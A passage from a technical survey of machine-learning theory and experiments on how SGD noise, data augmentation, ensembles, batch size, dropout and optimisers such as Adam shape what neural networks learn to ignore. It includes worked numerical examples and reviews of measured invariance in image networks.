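With one input, this reduces to the earlier formula, and noise shrinks the first-layer weight when it is larger than the output weight. With 1,000 inputs of variance 1, ‖x‖² is about 1,000, while (w·x)² is about 1 if w has length 1. Unless a is very small, the change is positive, so the first layer grows relative to the second. In both cases, noise moves the weights towards a balance between the layers' gradients, but from opposite sides. Demir and Doğan's networks start far below that balance, and most of the growth goes into irrelevant directions because nearly all directions are irrelevant.

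The last row of the table matters too, because a weight can be zero on average without being small. Suppose the task holds a hidden unit's output weight at 1, and the unit has a weight u on an irrelevant input that is randomly 1 or −1. If the label noise is also randomly 1 or −1, each SGD step with η = 0.1 and a batch of one multiplies u by 0.9 and then adds or subtracts 0.1. The average of u goes to zero, as Theorem 1 implies, but its typical size settles at about 0.23. GD would take u to zero because it averages the noise away. In this example, SGD noise therefore makes both the hidden unit and the output more sensitive to the irrelevant input. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 at the end of training reduces the typical size of u to about 0.07.

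## Training on randomly transformed data

SGD's own noise can make a network ignore a useless sensor, but not the position or orientation of an object. Data augmentation targets these nuisances by randomly rotating, shifting or flipping the training image at each step while keeping its label. This is injected noise that varies the nuisance itself and, unlike small noise along a tangent, it can be of any size.

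For squared error, one can write its effect exactly, without a Taylor expansion. Let g be a random transformation and let f̄(x) be the average of f(g·x) over g. Then

E[(f(g·x) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var[f(g·x)]

The variance is zero only if the network gives the same output for every transformed copy, so augmentation directly penalises a lack of invariance. But training minimises the sum of the two terms, so some variance may remain if it allows a better average.

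The theorems below assume that the transformations form a group, meaning that the set contains the reverse of each transformation and the result of applying any two in a row. The four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees are an example. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g and input x, where g acts on the output in the corresponding way. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

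### A flip and one weight

Suppose a model f(x) = wx + b is trained on data whose labels don't change under the flip x → −x. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for w is (wx + b − y)x on an example and (wx − b + y)x on its flipped copy, which average to wx². If the mean of x² is 1, each full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − η. At η = 0.1, ten steps take w from 1 to about 0.35, or from −1 to about −0.35.

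Each network is still sensitive to the flip, since its outputs at x = 1 and x = −1 differ by 0.7. But if both networks start with the same b, the average of their outputs is b at every step, including before training. Far from the data, at x = 100 and x = −100, each network's outputs differ by 70, but the average of the two networks' outputs is still b at both points.

### The average of very wide networks

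Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that the same thing happens in infinitely wide networks. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of networks that have the same design but different random starting weights. By their theorem, an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The theorem assumes a finite group, squared error, and gradient descent on a training set that contains every transformed copy of every example.

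The proof uses the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network this kernel stays fixed during training, so the average output at time t has a formula:

f̄ₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))) Y

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels. For a fully connected network and an invariant task, the argument has three steps:

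1. Transforming both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, Θ(g·x, g·x′) = Θ(x, x′).
2. Transforming the whole augmented training set only reorders it. Transforming the test input therefore has the same effect as reordering the training examples, and this reordering passes through the matrices in the formula to reach the labels.
3. All copies of an example have the same label, so the reordering leaves Y, and with it the output, unchanged.

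A real ensemble has finitely many members, so its average fluctuates around the average of an infinite ensemble. Gerken and Kessel bound the number of members needed for a given precision. If the members' outputs have variance 1, about 485 members are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of the infinite ensemble's with 95% probability, and halving the tolerance requires four times as many.

A test of the theorem on a physics problem used networks to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins. This energy does not change when the grid rotates by 90 degrees. On random inputs far outside the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied under rotation by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks.

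The gap was smaller in image classification, where convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with 16 rotations were tested on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave 12.8 of the 16 rotated copies the same class as the original, and an ensemble of 100 gave 15.2. A network with built-in rotation equivariance scored 15.1 rather than 16 because interpolating between pixels slightly breaks its symmetry.

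### Symmetric starting weights are enough

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) showed in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* that the result does not need infinite width. It also holds for SGD that transforms each example at random, and for continuous groups such as all rotations.

We can see why in the flip model. Suppose one run starts at w = 1 and uses a particular random sequence of flips. A second run that starts at w = −1 with the same b, and uses the opposite flip at every step, ends with the opposite w and the same b. If the two starting points are equally likely, so are the two runs, and the average of w over all runs is zero.

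In general, transforming a network's input has the same effect on an invariant output as transforming its weights in a matching way. The augmented loss is therefore the same for the original and transformed weights, and its gradient transforms along with the weights. With random augmentation, the gradient's distribution transforms this way, but the gradient from a single batch need not. If the distribution of weights is symmetric at the start of training, it stays symmetric throughout, and the average output is equivariant.

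The theorem has two main conditions. The starting weights must have a symmetric distribution, which ordinary Gaussian initialisation usually provides. Also, if the architecture allows a set of weights, it must allow the transformed version of them. For example, if the nonzero entries of a convolutional filter form a cross, they occupy the same positions after a 90-degree rotation, but the entries of a lopsided filter may not.

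The two authors trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on MNIST with random 90-degree rotations, then tested them on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, the ensemble with symmetric filters gave 3.89 of the four rotated copies of an image the same class as the original, compared with 3.66 for the ensemble with asymmetric filters. The theorem can't fully explain the asymmetric ensemble's score, and that ensemble became more invariant during training, which suggests that augmentation may also make an asymmetric distribution more symmetric.

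This theorem also holds for noiseless gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, so SGD noise does not create the invariance. When there is noise, the theorem only requires it to be symmetric.

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for a single training run. A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution over its weights, and its prediction is the average output of networks sampled from that distribution. If the distribution starts symmetric, gradient descent on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric, under conditions on the family of distributions. The average of T sampled networks still deviates from equivariance, but the deviation shrinks as 1/√T.

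The guarantee depends on the update rule. Dong and colleagues argue that AdamW, a variant of Adam, breaks the symmetry because it rescales the step for each weight separately. In their tests with AdamW, forcing the distribution to be symmetric early in training led to worse equivariance than forcing it later. But separate rescaling preserves symmetry when the transformation only reorders the weights, as a 90-degree rotation of a filter does, so their explanation may be incomplete.

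### What happens to a single network

Most people use a single network, for which an ensemble theorem guarantees very little. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, asked when augmentation keeps a single network equivariant. They studied the equivariant subspace, the set of weights for which every layer is equivariant. In the flip model, this subspace is the line w = 0.

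They proved that gradient flow on fully augmented data stays in this subspace if it starts there, provided that the architecture meets a symmetry condition like the one above and its trainable parameters are orthonormal coordinates for the allowed weights. Within the subspace, training can come to rest at the same points as it would for a network with built-in equivariance. But some points that are stable for the built-in network are unstable under augmentation, because the augmented network's weights can also move off the subspace if perturbed.

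Even with complete augmentation and no sampling noise, the best single network can fail to be invariant. Consider a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = c + ReLU(ux), trained on x = −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1. These data already contain every flipped copy. On the equivariant subspace, u is zero, the best c is 2/3, and the mean squared error is 0.22. Any small positive u then grows, and training ends at u = c = 1/2 with an error of 0.17. The output is 1 at x = 1 but 1/2 at x = −1, so the network is not invariant. Its mirror image, with u = −1/2, has the same error, and the average of the two networks is invariant and has an error of 0.125.

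SGD can also push a network off the subspace. Suppose each step in the flip model uses one randomly flipped example with x = 1 and a label that is randomly 1 or −1. Then w behaves much like the weight on an irrelevant input under label noise, and at η = 0.1 its typical size again settles at about 0.23 instead of zero.

Nordenfors and colleagues trained convolutional networks with built-in rotation invariance on MNIST, then removed the constraint and continued training with data augmentation. They used full-batch gradient descent and SGD at several batch sizes. Networks that met both conditions stayed close to the equivariant subspace, while those that failed either one drifted away from it.

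Adding a penalty to the augmented loss can keep the weights near the equivariant subspace. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) use a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from that subspace. They prove that, if the loss is smooth enough, a large enough γ makes the weights converge to the subspace exponentially fast. On MNIST, with SGD and random rotations, γ = 1 kept the augmented network close to the subspace, but a network without augmentation drifted considerably. At γ = 0.0001, the augmented network drifted too.

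In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) instead average the weights that one network passes through late in training. If SGD noise makes the weights fluctuate around an equivariant minimum, averaging cancels much of that noise. In the flip model with random labels, averaging over 1,000 steps reduces the typical size of w from 0.23 to about 0.03.

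Averaging also lowers the ordinary loss, so Huang and colleagues asked whether it improves equivariance by more than that. They split the weights near the minimum into an equivariant part and a remainder, and compared how much averaging reduces the remainder's contribution to the loss with how much it reduces the whole loss. For wide, well-trained ReLU classifiers, they derived a lower bound on the ratio of the first reduction to the second. In their synthetic test with four rotations, the bound was 1.31, and the measured ratio levelled off above it.

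They then tested image classifiers of several designs on five datasets. Averaging the weights made predictions more consistent under rotation in every combination they tried, by up to 8.14 percentage points, including one where accuracy fell. This suggests that SGD noise is part of what keeps a network trained on augmented data from being invariant. However, the theory assumes that the minimum is equivariant. The minimum of the one-unit network above is not, and averaging the weights around u = 1/2 would leave the output just as sensitive to the flip.

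### When augmentation matches built-in invariance

Deep linear networks do not have the problem of the one-unit network. Duan and Montúfar's *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* compares three ways of making these networks invariant: building the invariance in, fully augmenting the data, and penalising changes in output when the input is transformed. It assumes squared error, a finite group generated by one transformation (such as a 90-degree rotation), and enough data to vary in every input direction. The network computes Wx, where W is a product of weight matrices whose rank cannot exceed r, the width of the narrowest layer.

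They proved that training with augmentation and training with built-in invariance have the same critical points, the matrices at which the loss has zero slope. Averaging over the transformations turns the problem into approximating an invariant matrix Z, in suitable coordinates, by a matrix of rank r. Every critical point is a sum of r components from the singular value decomposition of Z. Each component is invariant, so every critical point is too. The r largest components give the only minimum, and all the other critical points are saddles.

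A penalty of finite strength leaves the target matrix with non-invariant components, which can create more saddles. With four inputs, four outputs, two invariant input directions and r = 1, the loss has two critical points with augmentation and four with the penalty. With the penalty, the minimum becomes exactly invariant only as the strength goes to infinity.

The paper's count of critical points for augmentation assumes at least as many outputs as invariant input directions. Its experiment does not meet this assumption, with nine outputs, 49 such directions and r = 5. In that case augmentation and the penalty both have 126 critical points, so the penalty adds no saddles.

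Duan and Montúfar trained a two-layer linear network on 1,000 small MNIST images and their rotations, leaving out the digit 9 because it looks like a rotated 6. The non-invariant part of W first grew and then fell towards zero with augmentation, but levelled off above zero with the penalty. Augmentation and built-in invariance reached similar accuracy, but augmentation needed four times as many examples and about four times as many weights.

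The equivalence does not generally extend to nonlinear networks or other losses. In the paper's tests with nonlinear activation functions, augmentation and built-in invariance gave similar final losses, but more expressive networks learned invariance from the data less easily.

### Hidden layers

Augmentation penalises only the variance of the output, so the hidden layers can keep information about the nuisance variable. Adding a second hidden unit to the one-unit network lets it compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which fits all three points and is exactly invariant to the flip. But the flip swaps the two hidden activations, so the hidden features are equivariant, and a new classifier could recover the sign of x from them.

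A narrow hidden layer can prevent features from responding to rotation when the output is invariant. In the two-layer linear experiment, the minimum has rank five and the hidden layer has five units, so the output weights use every direction in the hidden layer. An invariant output therefore requires invariant features, as it does at the noise equilibrium. With more than five hidden units, the extra directions could still respond to rotation.

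The ensemble theorems do not help someone who wants to reuse hidden features. One can average outputs across networks because each output stands for the same class in every network, but a hidden unit in one network has no particular relation to the hidden unit in the same position in another.

In practice, augmentation makes hidden features more invariant, but far from completely so. Lin and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of a photograph, with and without random affine transformations such as shifts and rotations. At the narrowest layer, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.09 to 0.18 out of 1, and also raised the equivariance score. In the later layers, which rebuild the spatial detail, it mainly increased equivariance, which suits this task because the labels should move with the image.

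### When the transformations are only a sample

An ensemble cannot train on every rotation, and one trained on a finite subgroup, such as 16 evenly spaced rotations, is exactly equivariant only to those. For other rotations, Gerken and Kessel bound the change in the infinitely wide ensemble's output by εC(x), where C(x) does not depend on the rotation and ε is the largest distance between any rotation and the nearest one used in training. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning from recorded data, extends this analysis to equivariant outputs by adding a second distance for how the outputs transform.

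The bound is weak for images because ε measures the distance between two rotations by the largest difference they can make to any possible image. With 16 training rotations, another rotation can be 11.25 degrees from the nearest one. In a 28-pixel-wide image, a turn of that size moves a point at the middle of an edge by almost three pixels. A single bright pixel there would no longer overlap its original position, so ε stays large until the rotations are less than about a pixel apart. The ensemble did better than the bound suggests. With 16 training rotations, its prediction stayed the same under more than 90% of randomly chosen rotations.

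Drawing a new random rotation at each step avoids this limit. Nordenfors and Flinth's 2024 theorem then gives exact equivariance to the whole group, even though each run uses only finitely many rotations. But the theorem requires the draws to be uniform over the group, so it doesn't cover the common practice of rotating images by at most a few degrees.

Suppose the only example in the flip model is x = 1 with label 1, training flips it 10% of the time, and w and b both start at zero. At η = 0.1, the average of w over many runs rises to 0.34 after ten steps and takes about 200 steps to fall below 0.01. If the flipped and unflipped copies were equally likely, the average would stay at zero. Uneven augmentation still leads to invariance here because only w = 0 fits both copies, but the ensemble is no longer invariant throughout training.

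Some datasets already contain the transformations without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) studies convolutional networks that reconstruct fine detail in turbulent flow through a channel. Their equivariance error under rotation fell with more training examples, whether or not the examples were randomly rotated. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, where the flow has a stronger preferred direction.

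## Whether SGD noise matters when each example is seen once

With random augmentation, a network rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Developers of large language models often train on each piece of text only once. Most of the theory so far assumes many passes over a fixed dataset, but SGD noise may have much less effect in a single pass.

### Repeated data and fresh data

In a fixed dataset of 100 examples, an input unrelated to the target still has a chance correlation with it of about 0.1. A large network that goes through these examples many times can fit them, including the chance correlation, in many ways. The resulting solutions have the same training loss but make different errors on new data. Noise that favours some of these solutions can therefore change the test loss and what the network ignores.

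In a single pass, every batch is a fresh sample. The chance correlations in one batch are unrelated to those in the next, so fitting them doesn't help on later batches. Each batch gradient is, on average, the gradient of the population loss, the expected error on new data, so training loss and test loss estimate the same quantity.

Noise could still matter when each example is seen once, because the population loss of a deep network, like its training loss, has many minima. If the inputs do not vary along some direction, fresh data do not constrain the weights along it, because the population loss does not depend on those weights either.

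### Lowering the noise partway through training

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared the two regimes on three tasks, using several batch sizes but the same learning rate for each.

| Network | Single pass | Many passes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNext-T, a convolutional network | ImageNet, 10 epochs with augmentation | 128,000 ImageNet images |
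| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

The ImageNet runs only imitate a single pass, since the network saw ten augmented versions of each photograph.

At equal numbers of steps, larger batches reduced the test loss faster at first when data was repeated, but then levelled off at a higher loss than smaller batches, whereas with fresh data they were better throughout. At equal numbers of examples, larger batches did worse on CIFAR-5m because they allowed fewer steps. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the benefit of small batches in a single pass is purely computational.

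Large batches could reach a lower loss because the noise in small batches merely slows training, or because it leads the network to a different solution. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues started runs with small batches and enlarged them partway through, from 32 to 512 on CIFAR-5m and from 64 to 512 on C4. On C4 they switched after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, with a delay on C4 but not on CIFAR-5m. When they made the batches smaller instead, the loss jumped and then followed the curve of a small-batch run. They call the path that training would take without noise the "golden path", and suggest that SGD follows it with some fluctuation.

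They prove a version of this for a quadratic loss with Gaussian gradient noise of constant strength. The average weights then follow gradient descent exactly, and the noise only adds variance, which raises the expected loss. The weight u on an irrelevant input, from the end of the discussion of shrinking weights, behaves this way. Its typical size was 0.23 with a batch size of one. Raising the batch size to 16 reduces this to about 0.06 within 20 steps, after which the earlier noise has almost no effect on u.

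Two networks can have equal losses and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared predictions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives both 0.5, the distance is 0.2. Soon after a network switched to large batches, its distance from a network trained with large batches throughout was about the same as the distance between two networks trained that way from different random starting weights. Without the switch, the distance stayed larger.

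This is good evidence that the noise did not lead to a lastingly different function on ordinary test inputs. It is weaker evidence about invariance, because two networks can agree on natural photographs but respond differently when only the lighting changes, and their hidden features can differ even where their outputs agree. Vyas and colleagues did not measure either difference. They also note that the golden path does not hold for the weights in any simple form. Some regularisation can still help in a single pass, since a little weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m.

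### Adding Gaussian noise to large batches

Small batches may help with repeated data because they are noisy, but an experiment in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) counts against the idea that artificial noise can replace the noise lost by using large batches. Differentially private training motivated the experiment. This method clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to limit how much a model reveals about any one training example. Large batches improve the privacy guarantee but had performed badly.

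They removed the clipping and trained a residual network with 25 million weights on ImageNet for 72,000 steps at each batch size. The learning rate was 0.5, and the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.0006 per weight at every batch size. The noise vector across all the weights therefore had a length of about 3, which was longer than the gradient throughout training in the run they measured. Small batches still did better than large ones.

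One likely reason is that the added noise is equally strong in every direction in weight space. Chaudhari and Soatto found that the sampling noise in their networks acted in at most 2% of those directions. If the same is true here, at least 98% of the added noise's squared length falls outside the directions where sampling noise acts. However, the comparison is confounded by the number of passes through the data. In 72,000 steps, training with a batch of 128 goes through ImageNet about 8 times, while training with a batch 16 times larger goes through it about 120 times, which gives the network more opportunity to fit chance correlations.

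In a small model, Sander and colleagues found that added noise could strengthen the effect of SGD noise. The model was a diagonal linear network with 100 inputs, of which five affected the target, and 40 training examples. Its coefficient on input i is w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ², where both weights start at α. With a smaller α, gradient descent reaches a solution that uses fewer inputs. SGD behaves roughly like gradient descent from a smaller starting value,

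αᵢ · exp(−2ηvᵢS)

where η is the learning rate, vᵢ is the mean square of input i and S is the training loss added up over time. Gaussian noise of relative strength σ contributes another factor of exp(−2ησ²S). It also pushes the weights outside the directions that the data span, which works against sparsity. At σ = 0.5 the benefit was larger, and the solution came closer to the true five-input one than plain SGD's did.

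The noise in this model differed from the noise in the ImageNet experiment. It was proportional to each weight and faded as the loss fell, because constant noise would have made the model diverge. The two results suggest that the effect of added noise depends on its structure as well as its size.

### Equal predictions from different features

The main argument that noise matters even in a single pass predates the golden path hypothesis. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, point out that text is partly unpredictable, so even a language model that gives every possible next word its true probability has a nonzero loss on each example. The gradient noise therefore never vanishes, and it plays the same role as artificial label noise in the analysis by Damian and colleagues.

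For cross-entropy loss at such an optimum, the covariance of a single example's gradient equals the Hessian of the population loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues use this equality to prove that SGD on fresh data drifts along the set of optimal solutions towards lower total curvature, at a rate proportional to 1/b. The drift takes on the order of b/η² steps, as does the shrinking of irrelevant weights. The theorem requires a very small learning rate and optimal solutions that form a smooth, connected set.

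Their experiments used artificial text for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Two transformers with 235 million weights both reached a loss of 3.20, one through ordinary training and the other with an extra objective designed to make its features less useful. A linear classifier on the features identified a hidden grammatical symbol with 55.7% accuracy for the ordinary model and 50.2% for the other. The second model's total curvature was more than twice as high. In other runs, accuracy kept rising and curvature kept falling after the loss had stopped improving.

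These models had different features even though they predicted the text almost equally well, so a comparison of predictions, like the one by Vyas and colleagues, could miss the difference. But Liu, Xie and colleagues used AdamW with a batch size of 4,096 in every run, so they did not show that noise caused the difference. They also studied models close to the lowest possible loss, which they say would take too much compute to reach on real text.

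Liu, Xie and colleagues give one example in which flatness is linked to an invariant feature. A one-layer transformer has to fill in a missing bracket in sentences made of equal numbers of left and right brackets. Two hidden units can solve this by comparing the numbers of left and right brackets, regardless of their order or the position of the gap. Many units with random weights can also solve the task, but their responses depend on both order and gap position. The paper proves that the flattest perfect solution transfers to a task that requires counting brackets, and it identifies the counting solution as flatter than the random one.

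The proof does not show that SGD finds this solution. The other brackets always determine the missing one, so every perfect solution has zero squared error on every example. The gradient noise is therefore zero at all of these solutions and cannot move SGD towards the flattest one.

### Batch size and dropout in language models

More recent experiments with real text are mostly consistent with what Vyas and colleagues found about the loss. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) tested a schedule that enlarges the batch during training. The schedule reached a final loss 0.005 lower than training with small batches throughout, in 43% fewer steps, and the resulting model did about as well on other tasks. If early noise had led to a better solution that was lost once the batches grew, we would expect the schedule to do worse. Training with large batches from the start took 75% fewer steps but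 gave the worst final loss.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the regimes. In language-model pretraining, adapting the batch size gave a lower validation loss than either small or large batches. In image classification over many epochs, adapting the batch size gave a lower training loss than small batches, but small batches could still give a lower test loss.

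*Nexus* (2026) provides some evidence that pretraining loss does not fully determine performance on other tasks. In models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, reducing the batch size from 256 to 128 raised the final loss by more than 0.02. Yet at the same pretraining loss, models trained with the smaller batch size performed better on other tasks, especially early in training. Liu, Xie and colleagues predict this kind of difference, but it could have causes other than invariant features.

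Injected noise also seems to lose its usual benefit when training makes a single pass over the data. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT, which fills in masked words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word. Dropout increased the loss and lowered scores on grammar and question answering, even when used only for the first 35% of training. It also made facts stored in BERT harder to change with one of two editing methods. Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout leads the model to store several copies of each fact, which fits dropout's bias towards redundancy.

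Dropout can still help when data are scarce. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found it effective in language models with fewer than 100 million parameters that overfitted small datasets. Dropout may also become relevant to larger models, because a shortage of high-quality text makes repeated passes over the same data more attractive.

### Batch size and Adam

Vyas and colleagues used plain SGD for only one of their three tasks. They trained their language model with Adam and their ImageNet network with AdamW. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so it changes all weights by roughly similar amounts even if their gradients differ greatly. Because gradient noise affects both averages, batch size can change which solutions Adam tends to reach in ways that have no counterpart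 in SGD.

When a linear classifier is trained repeatedly on examples that a straight boundary can separate, SGD approaches the same boundary at every batch size, the one with the largest Euclidean distance to the nearest example. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that full-batch Adam instead favours the boundary with the largest margin relative to its largest single weight, which encourages it to spread weight over many inputs. Adam loses this bias with a batch size of one, and on one structured family of datasets it provably approaches the same boundary as SGD.

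Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, study sharpness instead. Adam's settings β₁ and β₂ control how long it remembers past gradients and past squared gradients. Without sampling noise, Adam behaves as if its loss contained a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, with a coefficient proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

At the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is 9 − 999 = −990, and the negative sign means that Adam is biased towards sharper regions. Sampling noise adds terms that can offset this bias, so a larger β₂ should lead to flatter regions when batches are small and sharper ones when they are large. The effect reverses at a batch size of about twice the ratio of the gradient's total variance to its squared length.

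Cattaneo and Shigida found this reversal in a language model with 280 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any batch. So noise can affect the sharpness Adam reaches even in a single pass over the data. They measured sharpness with respect to the weights and did not measure how the model responded to its input.

Other work compares optimisers by their loss. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam in language modelling when batches are small. Dang (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, enlarged the batch 16-fold partway through pretraining. Over the next 8% of training, small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions closed up to 59.5% of the resulting gap in loss. Small-batch updates in an equal number of random directions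 barely helped, so much of the batch size's effect came from very few directions.

### Adam and rotated data

What Adam learns also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate clusters of points whose best boundary is curved. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best.

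DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the same data by π/32, or 5.6 degrees. Adam then learned a straight boundary further from the best one than gradient descent's was. They prove the corresponding result for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Under their conditions, a hidden unit's two input weights always take equal steps. Every unit's weights therefore end up along the same diagonal, and the boundary is x₁ = −x₂ whatever the angle of rotation. Gradient descent's boundary rotates with the data. The experiments used full-batch gradients, so they had no sampling noise.

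The same property affects nuisances that never vary. Suppose every training input lies on a line, x = s · (0.995, 0.098), which is the x₁ axis turned by 5.6 degrees. The target is s, and a linear model starts with both weights at zero. Gradient descent and SGD move the weights only along this line, so the output stays insensitive to changes perpendicular to it. The gradients for the two weights always have the same ratio, but Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which makes the two updates equal. Both weights therefore reach 0.915 at a perfect fit, and the output has a slope of 0.82 perpendicular to the line, even though the training data never vary in that direction.

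Changing the batch size or drawing fresh data from the same line would not alter this result. If the line were the x₁ axis, the second weight would stay at zero. But in images, most directions with little variation combine many pixels, and Adam can make a network sensitive to these directions when SGD would not.

DePavia and colleagues removed the dependence on rotation by estimating which directions in weight space have the largest gradients, then running Adam in coordinates aligned with them. This restored the curved boundary at every angle they show, but the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator had to be much larger than usual.

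## What trained networks are measured to ignore

No theorem so far predicts how invariant a real image network will be. Researchers have measured this since at least 2009, and the results depend on the transformation, the layer and the measure of invariance used.

### Depth in early networks

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, treated each hidden unit as a detector that either fires or doesn't. They set its threshold so that it fired on 1% of random image patches, then found the patches that activated it most and counted how often it still fired when those patches changed. The invariance score is this second rate divided by the original 1%, so a unit that fires on 26% of the changed patches scores 26, and the maximum is 100. The changes came from natural video clips that mainly showed a shift, an in-plane rotation or a rotation in depth. Each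 test covered up to five frames before and after the original, at 60 frames per second.

The first tests used stacked autoencoders, which are trained one layer at a time, without labels, to reconstruct their input. The best network of each depth, from one to three layers, was trained 100 times. The average invariance score rose with depth, too consistently to be chance. Deeper networks were slightly less invariant to shifts but more invariant to both kinds of rotation. The gain from depth was small compared with the effect of regularisation. In single-layer networks, the right combination of weight decay and a penalty on frequent firing raised the score from 25.9 to 32.4.

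The gain was much larger in a convolutional deep belief network, another unsupervised model, which has pooling built in:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting a striped pattern | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotating a striped pattern | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Shift in natural video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth in natural video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

A unit in the second layer takes input from 31 × 31 pixels, compared with 11 × 11 in the first, so the same movement is smaller relative to its input area. That may account for part of the gain. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that stacking layers was not enough and that mechanisms such as pooling mattered more.

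### One-pixel shifts

Pooling and convolution do not guarantee invariance to shifts. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often a pretrained network's most likely class changed. For versions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the class changed 5% to 14% of the time with crops like those used in training, and 11% to 29% of the time when they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background.

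Networks are sensitive to small shifts mainly because of subsampling, where a layer keeps only some activations, such as every second one. Suppose a feature detector outputs (0,0,0,1,0,0,0), and a one-pixel shift changes this to (0,0,1,0,0,0,0). Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values deletes the feature from the first output but not the second. Blurring with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 before subsampling gives (0,4,4,0) and (1,6,1,0). Both add up to 8, so a later layer that sums over positions gives the same result. But if the network subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU before summing, the sums become 0 and 1, so the output again depends on the shift. Azulay and Weiss found that the answers of networks with blurring still changed about 15% of the time on the shrunken photographs.

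Sensitivity to small shifts increased with depth. When new classifiers were trained on the intermediate layers of three networks, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers on early layers, and more often for those on deeper layers. This is compatible with Achille and Soatto's theorem about depth, because the theorem limits how much information a layer contains about position, but not how abruptly the layer's response changes with position.

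Training on random crops exposed the networks to many small shifts, which made them almost invariant to shifts of test photographs that resembled the training photographs. For the least typical test photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer nearly 30% of the time. ImageNet contains few small or off-centre objects because photographers usually centre their subject and photograph it from close up. A network without subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10, even for image sizes it had never seen, and about as accurate as one with subsampling. However, removing subsampling takes too much computation for large images.

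### Smooth deformations

A smooth deformation moves different parts of an image by slightly different amounts, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, generated random deformations that moved pixels near the centre by about one pixel. They compared two squared changes in the network's output:

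R = (change under a deformation) / (change under random pixel noise of the same size)

Before training, R was about 1, so the networks were about as sensitive to deformations as to noise. In a ResNet and an EfficientNet, a more recent convolutional design, training generally reduced R to between 0.01 and 0.1 on four image datasets. The reduction built up steadily from layer to layer and depended only mildly on augmentation. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, training increased R.

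Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2√R, with a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. By this formula, the error is about 6% at R = 0.1 and about 2% at R = 0.01. A low R doesn't show that a network is insensitive to deformations, because R is the network's sensitivity to deformations divided by its sensitivity to noise. More training data always made the networks more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither sensitivity alone predicted the test error nearly as well as R did.

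R began to fall after about 1,000 training images. For ResNets, it then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images. Petrini and colleagues found the same rate in a simple model where only one input direction affects the label. In that model, chance correlations among the N training examples leave weights of order 1/√N on the other directions, as in the two-input model without SGD noise. The squares of these weights are therefore of order 1/N.

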